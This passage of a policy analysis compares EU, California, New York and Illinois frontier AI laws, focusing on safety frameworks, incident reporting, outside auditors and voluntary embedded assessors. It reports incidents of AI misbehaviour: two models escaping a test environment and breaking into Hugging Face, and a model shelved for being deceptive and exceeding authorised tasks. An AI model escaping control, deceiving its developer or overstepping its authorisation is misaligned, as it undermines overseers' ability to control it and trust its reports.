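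An incident in July 2026 showed how much the EU depends on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer might therefore argue that it doesn't have to report an accident during internal testing, even though some of the worst accidents could happen then.

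### Who should write the details?

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave technical details to standards bodies. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that these bodies can draw on the people who know the technology best, respond quickly when it changes, and write rules that work across borders. Companies can also try competing standards and keep the ones that work. Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards have faults, but think they should be compared with real governments, which are often slow and short of experts, rather than with an ideal regulator.

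They argue for voluntary standards in place of much government regulation, and the EU's system loses some of the advantages they describe. Competition between standards matters less when only one of them brings a presumption of conformity, and a standard takes longer when it has to satisfy the Commission as well as the experts. The delay counts against using private standards this way when a law has a fixed start date, but it doesn't show that private standards are always slow.

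China moved faster than the EU. TC260 published its chatbot test requirements six months after the measures they supported took effect. Its task was narrower, because the requirements covered one type of product and mostly tested what the chatbot said. CEN and CENELEC had to agree on rules for systems as different as medical devices and exam software, and to turn fundamental rights into requirements an engineer can check.

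Industry influence is harder to solve than slowness. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that the people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. A large AI company can pay employees to spend years on a committee, which a charity usually can't afford. If the company gets vague wording into a standard, every firm that follows the standard gains legal protection.

Other groups do take part. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, though this doesn't show how often its proposals were accepted. Outsiders could judge that more easily if they could see who proposed each change. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make standards development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance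 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new regulation on how Europe makes standards (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

Another criticism is that companies may produce a lot of documents without making their systems safer. The Californian evidence on ISO 9001 gives reason to expect less from EN 18286 than CEN-CENELEC does, which writes that the standard "changes everything". The maker of the hiring program could have a procedure for checking data and a signed record that someone followed it, and the program could still mark women down.

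The EU could reduce this risk by regulating some results as well as procedures. Providers of hiring software could report the rates at which it recommends men and women in real use, and regulators could investigate large differences. New York City's experience suggests that the regulator should receive the figures directly and check that companies haven't left anyone out of them.

### What the evidence shows so far

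There is no evidence yet on the effects of the rules for high-risk systems, because they don't apply until December 2027. The AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but no known study has measured whether it improved how people use AI or reduced harm, and counting training courses would only measure compliance.

The rules for the most capable models are older, but their effect is hard to separate from what companies were doing anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law. If a developer tests its models more thoroughly now, the reason could be the Act, pressure from customers or the models having become more dangerous.

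The delay could help researchers study the high-risk rules. Regulators could start collecting recommendation rates from hiring programs now and continue after the rules apply. Programs released before 2 December 2027 will be exempt until their designs change, so researchers could compare them with programs that have to comply. The comparison would be imperfect because companies that rush to beat the deadline may be less careful than those that don't. Researchers would therefore need figures from before the deadline, which they can't get later if nobody records them now.

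## American frontier AI laws and their outside auditors

The United States has no national law like the EU AI Act, but three states have passed laws for frontier developers. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will apply from January 2027. All three require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so they mainly impose process requirements. From 2028, Illinois will also require these companies to hire an outside auditor every year, and California has started writing rules for auditors.

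### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU uses a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

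The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

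A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the tests, danger levels and safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year.

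Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a short report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

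California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The same penalty applies if the developer doesn't publish a required document, doesn't report a serious incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about its risks. A statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

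The maximum penalty of $1 million is very little for these companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3%. A late change to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

The penalty clause also leaves out smaller companies. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in revenue could train a frontier model. It would have to publish the basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do either.

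### Accidents and whistleblowers

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow enough that losing control of a model, or having one stolen, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody is known to have been hurt. SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

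The legislative analysis shows that lawmakers deliberately made some types of incident reportable only if they cause harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes informative near misses, like the one that prompted NiSource's warning about sensing lines.

Employees may tell the state about problems that their company doesn't report. SB 53 protects staff who manage safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If a company dismisses a safety researcher who made such a report, and the researcher shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every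 quarter.

Contractors lost this protection in the late changes. The law also protects only people who report a danger. It doesn't give any employee the power to stop a release, which supporters of licences for AI engineers want.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

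The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. But it gives the state more power to tighten the rules later, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and require developers to report or publish more. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, a phrase that SB 53 lacks.

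Large developers can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their owners and contacts, much as people must register to practice some professions. The developers also share the cost of running the office.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The table draws on the three laws and on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

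| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same |
| Who must write and follow a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who must report on new models | All frontier developers | Same | Same |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
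| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Company statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

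Lawmakers in California and New York also considered requiring audits. LegiPlex's *Senate Bill 53* describes a version of the California bill that required one every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly audit among the duties in New York's law, but the amended text doesn't include one.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

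The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the rules on frameworks, model reports and public statements. One of those rules requires the company to follow its framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises without copying anything or taking notes.

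The auditor then writes a report describing any material departure from the rules and the reasons for it. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over safety. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The signature is a little like an engineer's seal, but the auditor answers for the audit rather than the model, and doesn't need a licence.

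Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The law doesn't entitle officials to the full report, even if they ask for it, so they may know less about a problem than the auditor unless they obtain the rest through an investigation.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. But the auditor verifies compliance, not safety. For example, a company's framework might promise extra safeguards for any model that completes at least eight of ten practice cyberattacks. If a new model completes seven, the company can release it without those safeguards. The auditor can check that the company ran all ten attacks and counted honestly. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold should have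 been five, or whether the practice attacks resemble real ones.

An audit can still reveal things the public cannot otherwise learn, such as whether staff ran the promised tests before the release or wrote them up afterwards. Checking that requires access to the company's records, whereas anyone can read the framework on a company's website and see whether it covers the ten subjects.

Qualified auditors may be hard to find. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

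### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people and organisations that check AI systems (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation", and AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors.

SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can earn the new status. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and explain which benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also decide when to suspend an auditor, for instance for misleading the agency or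 having poor cybersecurity. Safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help develop the criteria.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary and flexible. The new status is therefore a certification rather than a licence.

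AB 1405 is closer to registration, though it also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. According to LegiPlex, an April 2025 draft would have let the public report misconduct by registered auditors.

Both laws resemble personnel requirements, but they apply largely to organisations and cover the people who check AI models rather than those who build them. Lawmakers have been more willing to set standards for auditors than to license AI engineers, perhaps because auditors have a narrower job and rules for them don't stop anyone from writing software. The Assure Act, proposed in December 2026, is not yet law.

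A voluntary certificate fails if too few people want it, as the American software engineering exam did. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek assessment. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified AI model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This is similar to the EU's presumption of conformity.

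Lawmakers dropped the presumption, so under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. The change probably makes the scheme less attractive to developers, but it avoids the serious danger that they would look for the most lenient organisation that could certify them in order to gain protection from lawsuits.

Illinois could create some demand for California's approval, because companies that need a yearly audit may prefer an approved auditor. But Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have to start without approval.

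### Proposals in Congress

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 introducing a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Several proposals in Congress would go further.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make government evaluation of advanced models compulsory. If officials wrote a fixed evaluation suite into the rules, this would be a tool requirement and would share China's problem of tests becoming outdated. Under a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, private verification bodies licensed by the government would do the checking instead. This is stricter than California's approach, which makes official status optional.

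Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason (2026). It also provides for permits and for bans on individuals. A ban on an individual is a true personnel requirement because it still applies if the person moves to another company.

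A federal law could also replace the state ones. A House draft from June 2026 would ban state AI development laws for three years, which could suspend most of what California, New York and Illinois have done. If the federal government instead adopts rules equivalent to Illinois's, the Illinois law lets a developer comply by following them, but only if they also require outside audits.

### What developers have done so far

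From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must report on whistleblowers. The figures will be anonymous and aggregated, so researchers won't be able to tell whether companies with stricter frameworks have fewer incidents.

For now, the most revealing evidence comes from checks companies agreed to voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners bank regulators place inside banks. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets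 out the terms.

| | Illinois audit | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law, from 2028 | Agreement | Agreement |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes the findings | The developer | METR | The assessors |
| What the developer can do | Redact the report to protect secrets, security or public safety | Require narrow redactions, but not block a report | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

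In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

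Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It isn't clear whether METR influenced the decision. But the episode suggests an outsider with good access can find problems in a company's published account of its risks. An auditor who checked only that the August report existed and covered the right subjects would have missed the problem.

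METR's finding doesn't mean that Anthropic broke the law. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can be wrong in good faith. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't include faster research itself. No state law required Anthropic to give METR access or allow it to publish.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is harder to classify. Reuters (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

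None of the three state laws prohibits releasing a model just because it fails an alignment test. SB 53 could have required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra only if the company's published framework promised not to release a model with those results. Otherwise OpenAI was free to release it, provided it reported the risks honestly. The company may have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

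Even if the framework did contain such a promise, OpenAI might have kept it without the law, since it had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 passed. The best evidence that the law matters would be a case where a company wanted to break a commitment but held back because of the legal risk. Companies rarely publish such deliberations, though an auditor or a whistleblower might see them.

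### Letting companies write their own frameworks

The main argument for self-written frameworks is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, which have much of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better rules later.

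*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, also recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The decline of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified supports this, since a developer can replace an obsolete test in its own framework within days.

Some contributors to the Carnegie report have close ties to the companies. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. This doesn't make their argument wrong, and they don't think SB 53 is enough, since they want California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure that the government hears about serious incidents.

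OpenAI also supports the state laws. It sees them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Large developers gain from having one set of rules instead of three. They also had little to change, because the major companies were already publishing frameworks, as the legislature noted in SB 53. The law probably requires more of companies that had published little, and of any company that is later tempted to drop its commitments.

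Critics object that a company that writes its own rules can make them as weak as it likes. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to the blog anintent. Outside audits only partly address this complaint, because the company still writes the rules it is audited against.

Making promises enforceable can encourage companies to promise less. Suppose Company A commits in its framework to four weeks of testing before each release, while Company B commits to "appropriate testing". If both test their next model for three weeks, Company A has broken its framework and could be fined, but Company B has probably complied. A lawyer at Company A would advise it to copy Company B's wording. Coglianese and Lazer identified a similar problem in rules that make firms fix every hazard they find.

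A company can also change the promises in its framework, and all three laws give it 30 days to publish a material change and explain the reasons. Company A could apparently cut its testing period from four weeks to two shortly before a release and publish the explanation after the model was in use. But it would have to describe its risk assessments when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

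States could fix much of this without choosing the tests. New York's office could use its rule-making power to require specific commitments, such as a stated test result that would stop a release, while letting each company decide what that result should be. It could also ask developers to announce any weakening of a framework before it takes effect. Competitors, journalists and customers could then compare different companies' limits, which they can't do if every company promises "appropriate" measures.

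### Paying the auditor

Illinois and California both try to keep auditors from favouring the developers that pay them. Illinois prohibits an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payments that depend on the audit's result. California's SB 813 also bars such payments, and limits fees to reasonable market rates.

These rules prevent a direct bribe, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year, which puts pressure on the auditor to please it. The pressure is greater because few companies are large enough for the law to cover. If an audit firm has five such clients that each pay $2 million a year, losing one costs it 20% of its income. A firm with 100 such clients would lose only 1%, so it would risk less by writing a critical report.

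Voluntary assessors also depend on developers for access. METR still criticized Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. An Illinois auditor will at least have a legal right to the documents it needs, and won't lose that right by writing an unwelcome report.

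A state could make auditors less financially dependent on developers by assigning the auditor itself and billing the developer. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so this wouldn't require a new kind of fee. Fixed terms of several years would also help, because the developer couldn't dismiss an auditor after one bad report. Either way, the state would need staff who can tell a careful audit from a careless one. New York City lacked such staff when it reviewed the audits of hiring software.
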